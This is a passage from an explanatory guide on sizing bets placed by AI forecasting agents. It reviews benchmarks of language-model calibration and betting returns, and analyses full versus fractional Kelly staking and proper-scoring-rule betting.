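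Few owners will have enough data to check every combination of forecast and price. A simpler check is to estimate the weight w in

outcome − price = w × (forecast − price) + error.

The agent's disagreements with the market are right on average if w is 1 and worthless if w is 0, as they are for the agent that always forecasts 60%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) fitted an equivalent formula to the forecasts of a system built on language models. On a set of liquid markets, where prices were more accurate than the system, its forecasts received about a third of the weight, and combining them with the prices beat either alone. An agent that is less accurate than the market can therefore still add information to the price, but at that weight a six-point gap between them would give an edge of only about two points. On a second set of questions, where the system beat the market, the weight was 0.87, with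 a confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.

The weight given to an agent's estimate can also differ between kinds of market. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, without seeing the prices. With web search, all ten had worse Brier scores overall than the market. Seven of them beat the market on toss-ups, where the price was between 40 and 60 cents, but none did where the price was within ten cents of $0 or $1. When Claude Opus 4.5 disagreed with the price by more than 20 percentage points, it won 81% of the time on toss-ups and 20% of the time on the near-certain markets.

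If a win in the second figure means that the side Claude favoured came true, that side cost at most ten cents, so winning 20% of the time would have made money with small equal stakes. But Claude's probabilities for those events were far too high, so Kelly stakes could still have lost money. The 81 near-certain cases also include repeated forecasts of the same markets, and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals. An owner could use such results to decide what to test next, but would need more evidence before using them to choose bets.

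### JockeyBench

*JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 language models on 324 Japanese horse races from January and February 2024. Each model studied earlier races and wrote a program that estimated every horse's chance of winning. It could revise the program after each of the ten race days, and it went through all the races five times. The researchers disguised the names and dates, hid the odds, and sealed the forecasts on the evening before each race.

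The researchers then applied fixed staking rules to the models' forecasts, so no model could lose money by applying a rule wrongly, as agents can in KellyBench, where they place their own bets. One rule staked 100 yen on each model's top pick in every race. The other bet on the top pick only when the odds made the bet look favourable, and staked the Kelly amount up to a cap of 1% of the bankroll. Both rules used the official payouts, from which the track had already taken about 20%.

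Every model had a negative mean return under both rules, and only 13 of the 145 runs with capped Kelly stakes ended in profit. The log gain in the table below is the average improvement in log score over assigning every horse the same probability of winning.

| Forecaster | Log gain | Return, capped Kelly | Return, equal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 0.523 | −3.2% | −7.8% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.525 | −12.4% | −10.9% |
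| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.453 | −21.2% | −13.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.471 | −22.8% | −16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | −0.218 | −67.5% | −40.7% |
| Closing market odds | 0.757 | not given | −19.4% |

The two return columns are not comparable. The Kelly column appears to show the change in the bankroll, whereas the equal-stakes column shows profit per yen staked. A run placed 163 bets on average, nearly all at 1% of the bankroll, so its stakes could add up to more than its starting bankroll, and it could then lose a larger share of that bankroll than of the money it staked. In three of its runs, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 22.7% of its starting bankroll but 15.9% of the money it staked. The larger losses in the Kelly column therefore don't show that Kelly staking did worse.

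The log scores alone would have ruled out betting. The best models scored 0.23 per race worse than the closing odds. A full-Kelly bettor who used their probabilities to spread the bankroll over all the runners would have lost about a fifth of it per race at the closing odds, even with no takeout. Yet 25 of the 29 models scored better than a forecast that gave every runner an equal chance, and the strongest beat a statistical model that the researchers had fitted to 20,730 races.

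Xie and colleagues also had nine of the models forecast each race themselves. When forecasting this way, seven of the nine underestimated their top picks' chances across all races. On the bets that the Kelly rule selected, all nine overestimated the chances, both when they forecast directly and when they forecast through programs.

| Model, forecasting directly | Bets | Average forecast | Share that won |
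|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | All top picks | 17.9% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Selected by the Kelly rule | 17.5% | 7.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Selected by the Kelly rule | 16.8% | 5.2% |

GLM-5.3-Flash's forecasts implied about 71 wins from its 422 settled bets, but it won only 22. Xie and colleagues attribute the pattern to the optimizer's curse. Timing probably contributed too, because the betting rule compared forecasts from the evening before with odds from just before the race. If a horse looked unwell that morning, its odds would lengthen, and the older forecast would make it look like a good bet.

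If GLM-5.3-Flash had staked 100 yen on each bet it selected, it would have lost 55.1% of the money staked, against 56.2% with the capped Kelly stakes. Both figures are per yen staked, so they are comparable, and they show that the model lost because of which bets it made. They do not show that full Kelly staking would have been harmless. The 1% cap applied to 96% of the bets in the main experiment, so the stakes were already nearly equal, and without the cap the model would have staked far more on the same bad bets.

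The selection effect also appears in the returns. GLM-5.3-Flash lost 31.6% with equal stakes on all of its top picks. The picks that the Kelly rule selected lost 55.1%, so the ones it rejected must have lost only about 13%.

An agent can make a profit even when it overestimates the chances of the bets it selects. One of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's six direct-forecasting runs made a small profit, and three winning tickets provided more than half of the payouts. In that run, too, the model gave its selected bets an average 17.9% chance of winning, but 9.0% of them won.

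Xie and colleagues also ran a version in which five of the models could see the odds. Their log gains rose to between 0.701 and 0.713, compared with 0.700 for the odds themselves. Most of the programs kept the market's ranking and adjusted its probabilities slightly. None did significantly better than a one-number correction of the odds, and three of the five models found no bets worth making, which was the right decision given the takeout. The models had to pay for other evidence and stopped buying it once they could see the odds, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have improved on the odds with free evidence.

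### How well calibrated language models are

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 Kalshi questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 had a calibration error of 0.120, three other models had errors of 0.284 to 0.298, and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had an error of 0.395. Only Claude had a better Brier score than a forecaster who gave every question a 40% chance, the share that resolved "yes". Nel concludes that all five were overconfident and that extended reasoning made calibration worse.

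The figure for GPT-5.2 is doubtful. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but the model gave only one answer below 50%, although most of the questions resolved "no". It probably stated its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. This would also explain why the paper reports two error rates for its answers above 90%: 28% when counting wrong answers, and 66% when counting events that did not happen. Even if so, GPT-5.2 was overconfident, with an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 65%. An owner should check which probability an agent is giving before betting money, because staking code that reads "95% sure of no" as a 95% chance of "yes" would bet nearly everything on the wrong side.

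More recent models were too cautious in a test on the 2026 World Cup. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches about a day ahead, with web search. All four models' top picks won more often than forecast, with calibration errors ranging from 0.068 for Gemini to 0.116 for Claude. This was partly because favourites won more often in this tournament than the betting odds implied. With so few matches, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically show an error of about 0.08, so the results are weak evidence of which model is best calibrated.

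The market had the best Brier score, 0.469 against 0.471 for the closest model. On log scores, Grok (−0.803) and Claude (−0.806) were slightly ahead of the market (−0.807). Grok's advantage of 0.004 per match is too small to distinguish from luck over 104 matches, and far too small to cover the bookmakers' margin of about 5%.

The models chose their own virtual stakes, and their returns ranged from −18% for Claude to +10% for Grok. Claude's forecasts were too cautious overall, but 58% of its bets went against the market's favourite, and those bets lost 24% of the money staked. ChatGPT and Gemini also lost money on such bets. Grok gained 33% on them by the paper's figures, though from only five bets, and Ding and colleagues nevertheless say that betting against the market was unprofitable for all four models. Putting $100 on the favourite in every match would have returned about 10%, so favourites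 doing well in this tournament explains much of Grok's success.

An agent that avoids extreme probabilities can bet too much on long shots. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that even models given market prices often avoided matching them when those prices implied that an outcome was almost certain. Suppose a "yes" contract is correctly priced at 97 cents, but the agent estimates the probability at 90%. Under the Kelly rule, it would put 7% of its bankroll on "no", which has only a 3% chance of winning. Over many such bets, the bankroll would shrink by an average of about 3.7% a bet. An owner should therefore check bets on long shots separately, because the agent's habit of avoiding extreme probabilities will make many of them look heavily underpriced.

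### Training models to be better calibrated

Ordinary training on reasoning problems can make calibration worse. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that the usual reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so a confident mistake is penalized no more than a cautious one. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a Brier score to the reward improves both accuracy and calibration.

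Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events. As rewards, they compared five proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. They tested the trained models on 965 other questions. Training on the log score produced the best calibration, cutting the calibration error from 0.110 to 0.043, and raised the average log score from −0.559 to −0.513. Training on the Brier score cut the calibration error to 0.057, while the least successful rule cut it only to 0.095. Most of these results come from a single training run per rule.

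The log-trained model also had the least random noise in its forecasts, according to a statistical model that separates noise from bias and useful information. Low noise helps in betting because an agent bets when its forecast differs from the price, and noise can cause that difference. The Brier-trained model's forecasts contained more useful information than the log-trained model's. Turtel and colleagues did not compare the forecasts with market prices, so their results do not show whether either model could bet profitably.

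Some calibration errors can be fixed without retraining. In JockeyBench, Kimi-K3's first program gave its top picks an average chance of 54%. The model then changed one setting to spread probability more evenly over the runners. This lowered the average to 29% and raised the log gain in that run from 0.093 to 0.383, without changing the top picks. An owner can make a similar correction using an agent's past forecasts, but should fit it on one set of events and test it on another. A correction based only on the forecast cannot help the agent that forecasts 60% every time, because its forecasts are already perfectly calibrated. The correction must also use the price to improve that agent's bets.

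## Choosing what part of the Kelly stake to bet

Few practitioners stake the full Kelly amount. Many stake half of it, and Wang and colleagues' Polymarket agent stakes a quarter. The usual reasons are that full Kelly produces violent swings in the bankroll, that bettors tend to overestimate their edges, and that even unbiased estimates contain errors. How much to cut the stake to reduce swings depends on how much risk the owner of the money will accept. The owner can use past bets to estimate how much to cut it for overestimated edges and estimation errors.

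### Smaller swings

A full-Kelly bettor on the coin that lands heads 60% of the time loses almost half the bankroll when three tails come up in a row. SimonM points out in the blog post *Never Go Full Kelly* that such a run happens about once every 24 flips.

Thorp gives a formula for this risk. If the probabilities are right and the individual bets are small, a bettor who stakes c times the Kelly stake has a chance of

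x^(2/c − 1)

of ever seeing the bankroll fall to a share x of its starting value. The exponent is 1 for full Kelly, 3 for half Kelly and 7 for quarter Kelly.

| Stake | Growth, as a share of the maximum | Chance of ever falling to a half | Chance of ever falling to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Half Kelly | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| Quarter Kelly | 44% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |

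These chances are the same from any starting date. A full-Kelly bettor who has turned $1,000 into $10,000 still has a 50% chance of seeing the bankroll fall to $5,000. Thorp reports that most of the gamblers and investors he knew strongly preferred something close to half Kelly, even though it reduced their growth by a quarter.

An owner can choose a multiplier by asking how large a loss they would risk for an equal chance of doubling the bankroll. A full-Kelly bettor, who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, would accept a loss of up to 50%. *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators* (Rising and Wyner, 2012) shows that the best multiplier is approximately 1 divided by a person's relative risk aversion, a standard measure that equals 1 for the full-Kelly bettor. Half Kelly therefore suits someone with a risk aversion of 2, who would accept a loss of at most 33% in the same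 gamble. Quarter Kelly suits someone with a risk aversion of 4, who would accept a loss of at most 19%.

Downey (2023), in *Why fractional Kelly*, applied a different kind of caution. He simulated 100 bettors who each made 100 bets, and chose the stake that gave the best result to the bettor at the 10th percentile instead of the median. For an even-money bet with a 70% chance of winning, this lowered the best stake from 40% of the bankroll to 28%, a multiplier of 0.7. For a bet with a 30% chance and net odds of 4, it lowered the stake from 13% to 5%, a multiplier of 0.4. The multiplier therefore depends on the bet, and also on the length of the simulation, because over a long enough series even the unlucky bettors do best near full Kelly.

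All of this assumes that the bettor knows the true probabilities. If the true edge is half what the bettor believes, a bettor who intends to stake half Kelly actually stakes full Kelly, and has a 50% chance of seeing the bankroll halve at some point. A bettor who intends to stake full Kelly actually stakes double Kelly, and will eventually see the bankroll halve.

### Overestimated edges

Thorp argues for cutting the stake mainly because bettors overestimate their edge more often than they underestimate it. A betting system's past record may be partly due to luck or to a search through old data. A system that works attracts competitors whose money moves the prices. Sports leagues change their rules, and exchanges change their fees. Even at blackjack, where a player can calculate the odds, tired players make mistakes and casinos shuffle badly.

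The table below shows growth as a multiple of what the bettor expects from full Kelly, when the true edge is 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times the estimate. The half- and full-Kelly figures are Thorp's, and the other columns come from the same approximation.

| True edge, relative to the estimate | Quarter Kelly | Half Kelly | Full Kelly | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
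| 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

Thorp concludes that staking between half and full Kelly protects the bettor and is likely to reduce growth by no more than 25%. That holds if the estimate is right or too high. If the true edge is one and a half times the estimate, half Kelly gives up 44% of the available growth.

Multiplying the Kelly stake by λ keeps growth positive as long as the true edge is more than λ/2 times the agent's estimate. Growth is therefore positive at half Kelly if the true edge is more than a quarter of the estimate, and at quarter Kelly if it is more than an eighth. No positive multiplier makes growth positive if the true edge is zero or negative, as it probably was on most of the bets that the Kelly rule selected in JockeyBench.

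Thorp also says that overbetting reduces growth much more than underbetting. Doubling the right stake does reduce growth much more than halving it, but betting a given amount too much does not reduce growth much more than betting the same amount too little.

In horse racing, a small error in a probability estimate can make the stake several times too large. At a track that keeps 20% of the money, a horse that attracts 10% of the bets returns $8 per dollar staked. If its true chance of winning is 13%, the edge is 4%. A model that estimates the chance at 14% calculates an edge of 12%. This error of one percentage point triples the stake, and an agent that bets full Kelly on the estimate will see its bankroll shrink over many such bets.

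Bill Benter, who ran a computer betting operation on Hong Kong races, advised against staking the full Kelly amount. *Bill Benter (1994) Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, a summary by cyda (2020), describes a system that combined a statistical model of the horses with the probabilities implied by the public's bets and made significant profits over five years. This combination moved Benter's probabilities towards the market's before any cut in the stake.

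In 1994 Thorp put up $50,000 to test a sports betting system, and deliberately entered conservative estimates of its edge into the Kelly formula. After 101 days the profit was $123,000, compared with a predicted profit of about $89,000. Thorp suspects that luck explains only part of the difference. An owner who lowers an agent's estimates this way, and also bets only a fraction of the Kelly stake to allow for overestimation, corrects for the same error twice.

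Beggy (2023) estimated true probabilities from the average of several bookmakers' odds, then looked for bookmakers whose odds were too generous. Full Kelly led to bankruptcy in every scenario, and Beggy recommends half Kelly with a 10% threshold. These results are weak evidence for half Kelly in particular. A bettor who follows the Kelly formula never stakes the whole bankroll on an uncertain bet, so the bankruptcies probably came from something the formula leaves out, such as minimum stakes or wrong probabilities.

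### The best multiplier when estimates are noisy

An agent whose errors average out to zero should still cut its stake. Let m be the true edge on a bet and m + e the agent's estimate, where the error e has a mean of zero and a variance of v. The agent stakes λ times its estimated Kelly stake, or λ(m + e)/s², where s² is the variance of the profit per unit staked. The small-edge approximation for growth gives

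g ≈ [λm(m + e) − λ²(m + e)²/2]/s².

Over many such bets, m + e averages m, but its square averages m² + v. The average growth rate is therefore

[λm² − λ²(m² + v)/2]/s².

The errors cancel in the first term, which is the expected profit, and add up in the second, which is the cost of fluctuations. Setting the slope with respect to λ to zero gives the best multiplier:

λ = m²/(m² + v).

With this multiplier, the agent keeps a share λ of the growth it would have with perfect knowledge.

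Suppose the true edge is 4%, as on an even-money bet with a 52% chance of winning. If the typical error in the estimated edge is also four points, the best multiplier is 16/(16 + 16), or one half. If the typical error is eight points, the best multiplier is 16/(16 + 64), or one fifth. At even money, these errors are only two and four percentage points of probability. An agent that knew the true probability and bet the full Kelly stake would grow its bankroll by an average of 0.080% a bet.

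| Multiplier | Growth per bet, four-point error | Growth per bet, eight-point error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000% | −0.240% |
| 1/2 | 0.040% | −0.020% |
| 1/4 | 0.030% | 0.015% |
| 1/5 | 0.026% | 0.016% |

Quarter Kelly does reasonably well in both columns, while half Kelly loses money in the second.

Baker and McHale reached a similar result in *Optimal betting under parameter uncertainty* (2013), without assuming a small edge. They held the true probability fixed, let the bettor's estimate vary around it, and looked for the multiplier that maximizes expected log growth, which they call a shrinkage factor. Morse, in *Fractional Kelly*, repeated the calculation for an even-money bet with a 70% chance of winning. The best multiplier was about a half when the estimate had a typical error of 20 percentage points, and close to 1 when the error was five points. The simple formula gives 0.50 and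 0.94 for these two cases.

Baker and McHale also proved that, in their model, a bettor who can take either side of the bet always does best by staking less than the full Kelly amount, whatever the distribution of the errors. An agent that can only buy one side doesn't bet when its estimate is very low, so it avoids some of its worst bets. In the example with a 4% edge and normally distributed errors, this raises the best multipliers from 0.50 to 0.56 and from 0.20 to 0.34.

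The difficulty in using the formula is that nobody knows m. SimonM suggests putting in the gap between the agent's probability and the price on each bet, so that the multiplier is

(p − q)²/((p − q)² + σ²),

where σ is the typical error in p. This version trusts large disagreements most, and those are the bets where the selection effect inflates the believed edge by the most points. Suppose that prices are typically wrong by four percentage points, that the agent's typical error is also four points, and that both kinds of error are independent and normally distributed. On average, half of every gap is then real, whatever its size. For a gap of 12 points, SimonM's version gives a multiplier of 0.9, which is 1.8 times the right stake and leaves the agent with only 36% of the available growth. For a gap of two points it gives 0.2, which is less than half the right stake.

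It is better to treat m² as the average squared edge over all the bets the agent considers at similar prices. The multiplier is then the same for every bet and equals the weight w from the regression of (outcome − price) on (forecast − price). An owner can estimate w from past forecasts without knowing v separately. The weight also reflects the habit that worried Thorp. If the gaps between an agent's forecasts and the prices are always exactly twice as large as they should be, w is one half even though the forecasts contain no random error.

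### Cutting the stake as a change of forecast

Rising and Wyner consider an investor who estimates the average returns of several assets from past data. The investor moves every estimate the same fraction of the way towards the interest rate on cash, which statisticians call shrinkage, and then invests the full Kelly amounts. Under the small-edge approximation, this portfolio is identical to a fractional Kelly portfolio built from the uncorrected estimates. For example, moving the estimates halfway to the interest rate gives half Kelly.

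Statisticians have long known how much to shrink an estimate to minimize its expected squared error. For a single asset, Rising and Wyner multiply the Kelly stake by m²/(m² + v), where m is now the average return above the interest rate. If the estimate is the average result of n past bets, then v is s²/n. A bettor who infers a 4% edge from even-money results alone therefore needs 625 bets to justify half Kelly, and more than 5,600 to justify nine tenths.

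They conclude that fractional Kelly works well because it reduces estimation error, not because it reduces risk. They tested this in 1,000 simulations, using portfolios of 25 randomly chosen American shares. Portfolios with shrunken average returns and estimated covariances lost far less growth than portfolios with unshrunken average returns and the true covariances, so errors in the average returns caused most of the lost growth. An owner may still want smaller swings for their own sake.

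For a yes/no contract, Beygelzimer and colleagues give an exact equivalence. Staking λ times the Kelly stake is the same as staking full Kelly on the belief

p′ = λp + (1 − λ)q,

because p′ − q equals λ(p − q). If an agent believes 60%, the price is 50 cents and λ is one half, then p′ is 55%. Full Kelly on 55% stakes 10% of the bankroll, and so does half Kelly on 60%.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also show how an agent might choose λ, the fraction of the Kelly stake it bets. If the agent's belief carries as much information as t observations of similar events, and the market's price as much as t′, then λ is t/(t + t′). An agent with the equivalent of 50 observations against the market's 150 should bet quarter Kelly. In theory, λ should be zero among fully rational traders, since the price would already reflect everything any of them knows. The researchers note that people trade anyway, but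 that it is often wise to give the crowd a lot of weight. In an online contest called ProbabilitySports, the plain average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

With fees, betting half Kelly is no longer equivalent to moving the agent's probability halfway to the market's. Suppose the market's probability is 50%, but the bookmaker's margin raises the cost of a contract to 52.65 cents. The agent believes 55%, and its record supports a weight of one half on that belief. The corrected probability is 52.5%, which is below the cost, so the agent should not bet. Half Kelly computed from the uncorrected 55% would still stake 2.5% of the bankroll and would lose money on average. It is safer to correct the probability first, compare it with the full cost, and then compute the stake.

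Beygelzimer and colleagues propose adjusting the multiplier as results come in. The agent starts by giving its own forecast and the market's price equal weight, then raises the weight of whichever predicts better. This amounts to keeping half the money in cash and betting full Kelly with the other half, without ever moving money between the two. The agent can lose at most half its bankroll, and if its forecasts are good, the betting account grows to hold most of the money. But the method can only be used to identify the better predictor. An agent that is less accurate than the market can still do best by giving its own forecast a weight of a third, yet its full-Kelly account would slowly shrink toward zero. An owner could avoid this by opening further accounts that bet a quarter and a half of the Kelly stake.

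### The dispute over uncertainty

SimonM's post led to an exchange with Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, over whether uncertainty is a reason to bet less at all. Both consider a bettor who forms an estimate p̂ and stakes k times the Kelly stake f(p̂). SimonM, following Baker and McHale, averages

p ln(1 + bk f(p̂)) + (1 − p) ln(1 − k f(p̂))

over the estimates the bettor might form, where p is the true probability. The best k is then below 1. Demski replaces p outside the logarithms with p̂, because a bettor has nothing better to go on, and the best k is then exactly 1. On this view, a person with logarithmic utility has already included every doubt in the probability, so cutting the stake afterwards counts the doubt twice.

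For example, suppose every coin in a large collection lands heads 60% of the time, but an agent rates half of them at 50% and the other half at 70%. Its estimates are right on average. At even money, the full Kelly stake based on those estimates is nothing on each coin in the first group and 40% of the agent's bankroll on each coin in the second. But the coins in the second group land heads 60% of the time, so the best stake on them is 20%, which means multiplying the full Kelly stake by one half. Demski's calculation would recommend the full 40%, because it treats the agent's 70% estimate as correct.

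Demski replies that an agent in such a case should notice that its 70% forecasts come true 60% of the time, and correct them. SimonM answers that the argument does not depend on poor calibration, since a forecaster who always says 50% can be perfectly calibrated and still ought not to bet. Demski attributes this to the counterparty knowing more, and says the counterparty's odds should have changed the forecaster's mind.

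Both points hold, because they apply to different estimates. Demski's argument is correct for a bettor whose probabilities are calibrated given the market price, and full Kelly gives that bettor the fastest growth. SimonM's model describes estimates that are unbiased but have not yet been corrected for the price. Demski remarks that averaging one's belief with the market's is "actually full Kelly" on the final probability, and SimonM accepts this. Demski also says that full Kelly does seem too high in some sense, and objects only to this particular argument against it.

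The owner of an AI agent can treat the agent's 60% as evidence, along with the price and the agent's past record. If the owner concludes from all of this that the probability is 55%, the right stake for someone with logarithmic utility is full Kelly on 55%. At even odds, the agent's log will record that stake as half Kelly on 60%. The owner should start a new record after replacing the agent's language model, because the old record is weak evidence about the new model's forecasts.

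Downey's simulations fit Demski's argument. For an even-money bet with an average winning chance of 70%, Downey drew each bet's actual chance from a normal distribution. A standard deviation of five percentage points lowered the best stake only from 40% of the bankroll to 38%, and one of 20 points lowered it to 36%. In theory the best stake should hardly change, because bets whose chances average 70% win 70% of the time. Some of the drop at 20 points comes from cutting off chances above 100%, which lowers the average slightly, and the rest is probably simulation noise.

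With the same 70% chance and 20-point spread, Baker and McHale's model halves the stake. The results differ because Downey's simulation varies the true probability while the bettor always stakes the same amount. In Baker and McHale's model, the true probability is fixed and the bettor's estimate varies, so the bettor stakes most after overestimating it. Their model is the one that applies to a betting agent that reacts to noise in its own estimates.

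In SimonM's other argument, about the market's information, the agent's forecast gets a weight equal to the share of the gap between forecast and price that comes from error in the price. An agent as accurate as the market should bet half Kelly, and one whose typical error is twice the market's should bet a fifth. This assumes that the errors are independent, but language models often read the same news as traders and may make the same mistakes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the forecast of the agent with twice the market's error should get no weight, because its disagreements with the price contain no usable information.

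Before the 2020 American presidential election, for instance, betting markets gave Joe Biden about a 60% chance of winning, and the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave him about 90%. A bettor who trusted FiveThirtyEight's forecast and bet full Kelly would have staked 75% of their bankroll. A full Kelly bettor who gave the forecast and the market equal weight would have put Biden's chance at 75% and staked 37.5%.

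### Whether Kelly can be too cautious

Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017), in *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative*, argue that the Kelly stake is sometimes far too small. Their simplest example is a gamble that almost always wins $1 per unit but very rarely loses $100 per unit. However unlikely the loss, a Kelly bettor never bets more than 1% of the account, because a larger bet could leave the account below zero. They contrast this with a bettor who relies on past results. If the loss has a one-in-a-thousand chance, 50 past results will usually not include it, so this bettor will stake everything.

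The 1% limit is less cautious than it sounds, because it measures the possible gain. At a one-in-a-thousand chance of loss, the Kelly bet would either gain 0.9% of the account or lose 90% of it. Buying a contract at 99 cents offers nearly the same payoffs, and there the limit means only that a trader cannot stake more than the whole bankroll. The bettor who trusts the 50 results would owe about 99 times the money in the account after the first loss.

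Their argument is stronger when a mathematical model allows losses that will never happen. If an analyst describes returns with a normal distribution, the model allows unlimited losses, and the Kelly stake is zero however good the investment. When Hsieh and colleagues instead drew a million samples from such a distribution, the best stake was about 20% if the average return equalled the standard deviation, and about 90% if it was four times as large. An agent that sells options or trades on credit would need to watch for this. An agent that buys yes/no contracts can lose only its stake, so it does not have this problem.

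### Fractional Kelly on real odds

*Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues, 2021) compared staking rules on 2,700 Korean horse races, 16,000 American basketball games and 32,000 football matches. A statistical model for each sport supplied the probabilities. The researchers used one part of the data to choose the multiplier, aiming for the highest median final bankroll while keeping the risk of a sizeable loss low, then tested it on another part. They repeated the test 1,000 times, reshuffling the games and leaving out a random 10% each time. They counted a bettor as ruined if the bankroll ever fell below 0.01% of its starting value.

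The second column below shows how much better or worse the model's average log score was than that of the odds. The final bankrolls are multiples of the starting sum.

| Sport | Model's log-score advantage | Bookmaker's margin | Median final bankroll, full Kelly | Ruined, full Kelly | Median final bankroll, fractional Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse racing | 0.0022 | 20% | 4.11 | 0.6% | 3.39 |
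| Basketball | −0.0146 | 3.8% | 0.0000091 | 100% | 2.40 |
| Football | −0.013 | 3% | 0.0000000023 | 100% | 10.05 |

No fractional Kelly bettor was ruined in any of the three sports. In horse racing, where the model was slightly more accurate than the odds, fractional Kelly kept 86% of full Kelly's growth in the median bankroll, measured in logarithms. In basketball and football, where the models were less accurate than the odds, full Kelly lost nearly everything, but fractional Kelly still made money. This fits the equivalence between fractional Kelly and betting on a blend of the model's forecast and the odds, because a less accurate model can still add information to the odds. Capping the size of single bets changed the fractional Kelly results very little.

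Each of the 1,000 runs uses mostly the same games with the same results, so the absence of ruin shows that the order of the games hardly mattered. It does not show that the strategy would survive a different set of seasons. Uhrín and colleagues do not report which multipliers they chose, so their results support tuning the multiplier on past data but do not favour a half or a quarter. They had thousands of games to tune it on, and few owners of a new agent will have that much data.

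### Picking a number

A short record leaves the weight w very uncertain. If an agent's forecasts typically differ from prices near 50 cents by six percentage points, then 1,000 independent bets give an estimate of w with a standard error of about 0.26. That error is too large to tell whether the agent should bet a quarter or half of the Kelly stake.

The multiplier that maximizes expected growth is the owner's expected value of w. If the owner thinks w is equally likely to be one quarter or one half, that multiplier is three eighths, and betting a quarter of the Kelly stake gives the same expected growth as betting half. A quarter is the better choice of the two because betting half has four times the variance.

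An owner's expectation of w should also account for how similar agents have done. If the estimate from past agents is about 0.25, give or take 0.25, and the estimate from the new agent's first 1,000 bets is 0.5, the combined estimate is about 0.37. This correction matters most when the owner has tried several agents and kept the one with the best record, because that record probably includes some luck.

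The multipliers in the table correct for forecast errors. They apply to bets that still look favourable after fees when the corrected probability is used. An owner who also wants smaller swings can multiply the table's figure by a second number, such as one half for a risk aversion of 2. If the table's figure is also one half, the result is quarter Kelly.

| Evidence about the agent | Multiplier |
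|---|---|
| No sealed forecasts scored against prices | 0, with practice bets only |
| A long record in which w is close to zero | 0 |
| A long record with w between 0.2 and 0.35 | One fifth to one third |
| About 1,000 bets that suggest w is 0.5 | One quarter to three eighths |
| Several thousand bets that suggest w is 0.5 | One half |
| Several thousand bets that suggest w is close to 1 | Three quarters to full |
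| Probabilities known from the rules of the game | Full |

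## Staking rules that do not treat the forecast as true

Fractional Kelly computes a stake from the agent's forecast and then reduces that stake. Other rules use the forecast differently or not at all. Each of these other rules has a mathematical guarantee but also requires the owner to know something else about the forecasts or the market.

### Proper betting

Gu and colleagues derive the bet from a proper scoring rule on which the forecaster beats the market. Every proper scoring rule has a convex function G that gives the expected score of a forecaster whose probabilities are right. In their method, proper betting, the number of contracts the bettor holds on each outcome is the slope of G at the forecast p minus its slope at the market price q. This is 2(p − q) for the quadratic (Brier) score and ln p − ln q for the log score. A negative number means betting against the outcome.

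Their three-outcome example, in which Kelly betting loses 28% of the bankroll on average, shows the difference. The table gives the positions for a bankroll of $1. A Kelly bettor buys p/q contracts on each outcome, or 0.8, 3.2 and 0.4 contracts. Holding one contract on every outcome is the same as holding $1 in cash, so the table shows each number minus one.

| | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
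|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Price | 80 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| True probability | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Kelly position | −0.20 | +2.20 | −0.60 |
| Quadratic position | −0.32 | +0.44 | −0.12 |

The Kelly and quadratic positions both bet against the first and third outcomes. The contract on the first is overpriced by 70 cents, the one on the third is underpriced by 70 cents, and the one on the second is priced correctly. On average, the Kelly position therefore earns 0.14 on the first outcome and loses 0.42 on the third, for an expected loss of 0.28. The quadratic position earns 0.224 and loses 0.084, for an expected profit of 0.14. Kelly does worse because it divides the gap between forecast and price by the price, so it bets most heavily against the cheap third outcome, where the forecast is worst.

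Kelly fails here because its growth rate depends on the log score, and this forecaster beats the market on the quadratic score but loses to it on the log score. The proper bet for the log score also fails, with an expected loss of 0.49. The owner therefore has to know on which score the agent beats the market.

The guarantee comes from an identity:

expected profit = score advantage + divergence between forecast and price − cost of moving the price.

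For the quadratic score, the divergence is the sum of the squared gaps. In the example, the score advantage is 0.062 and the divergence is 0.078, for a total of 0.14. The divergence is never negative, so a forecaster who beats the market on the chosen score makes money on average, as long as its orders don't move the price too much. Gu and colleagues also prove that essentially no other strategy has this property.

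On a single yes/no contract, the guarantee holds for a bet of any size, because if the forecast beats the price, any bet on the side it favours makes money on average. Size matters over many contracts. Let p be the forecast, q the price, and w the weight from the regression of (outcome − q) on (p − q). The quadratic rule buys 2(p − q) contracts and earns 2(p − q)(outcome − q), which adds up over all contracts to 2w times the sum of (p − q)². The rule therefore makes money before fees whenever w is positive, while an agent needs a w above one half to beat the market's Brier score.

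The quadratic rule also buys far fewer contracts than Kelly on near-certain events. If both rules are scaled to buy the same number of contracts at 50 cents, the quadratic rule buys about a fifth as many as Kelly at 5 or 95 cents for the same gap between forecast and price. That suits language models, whose disagreements with near-certain prices have been especially unreliable.

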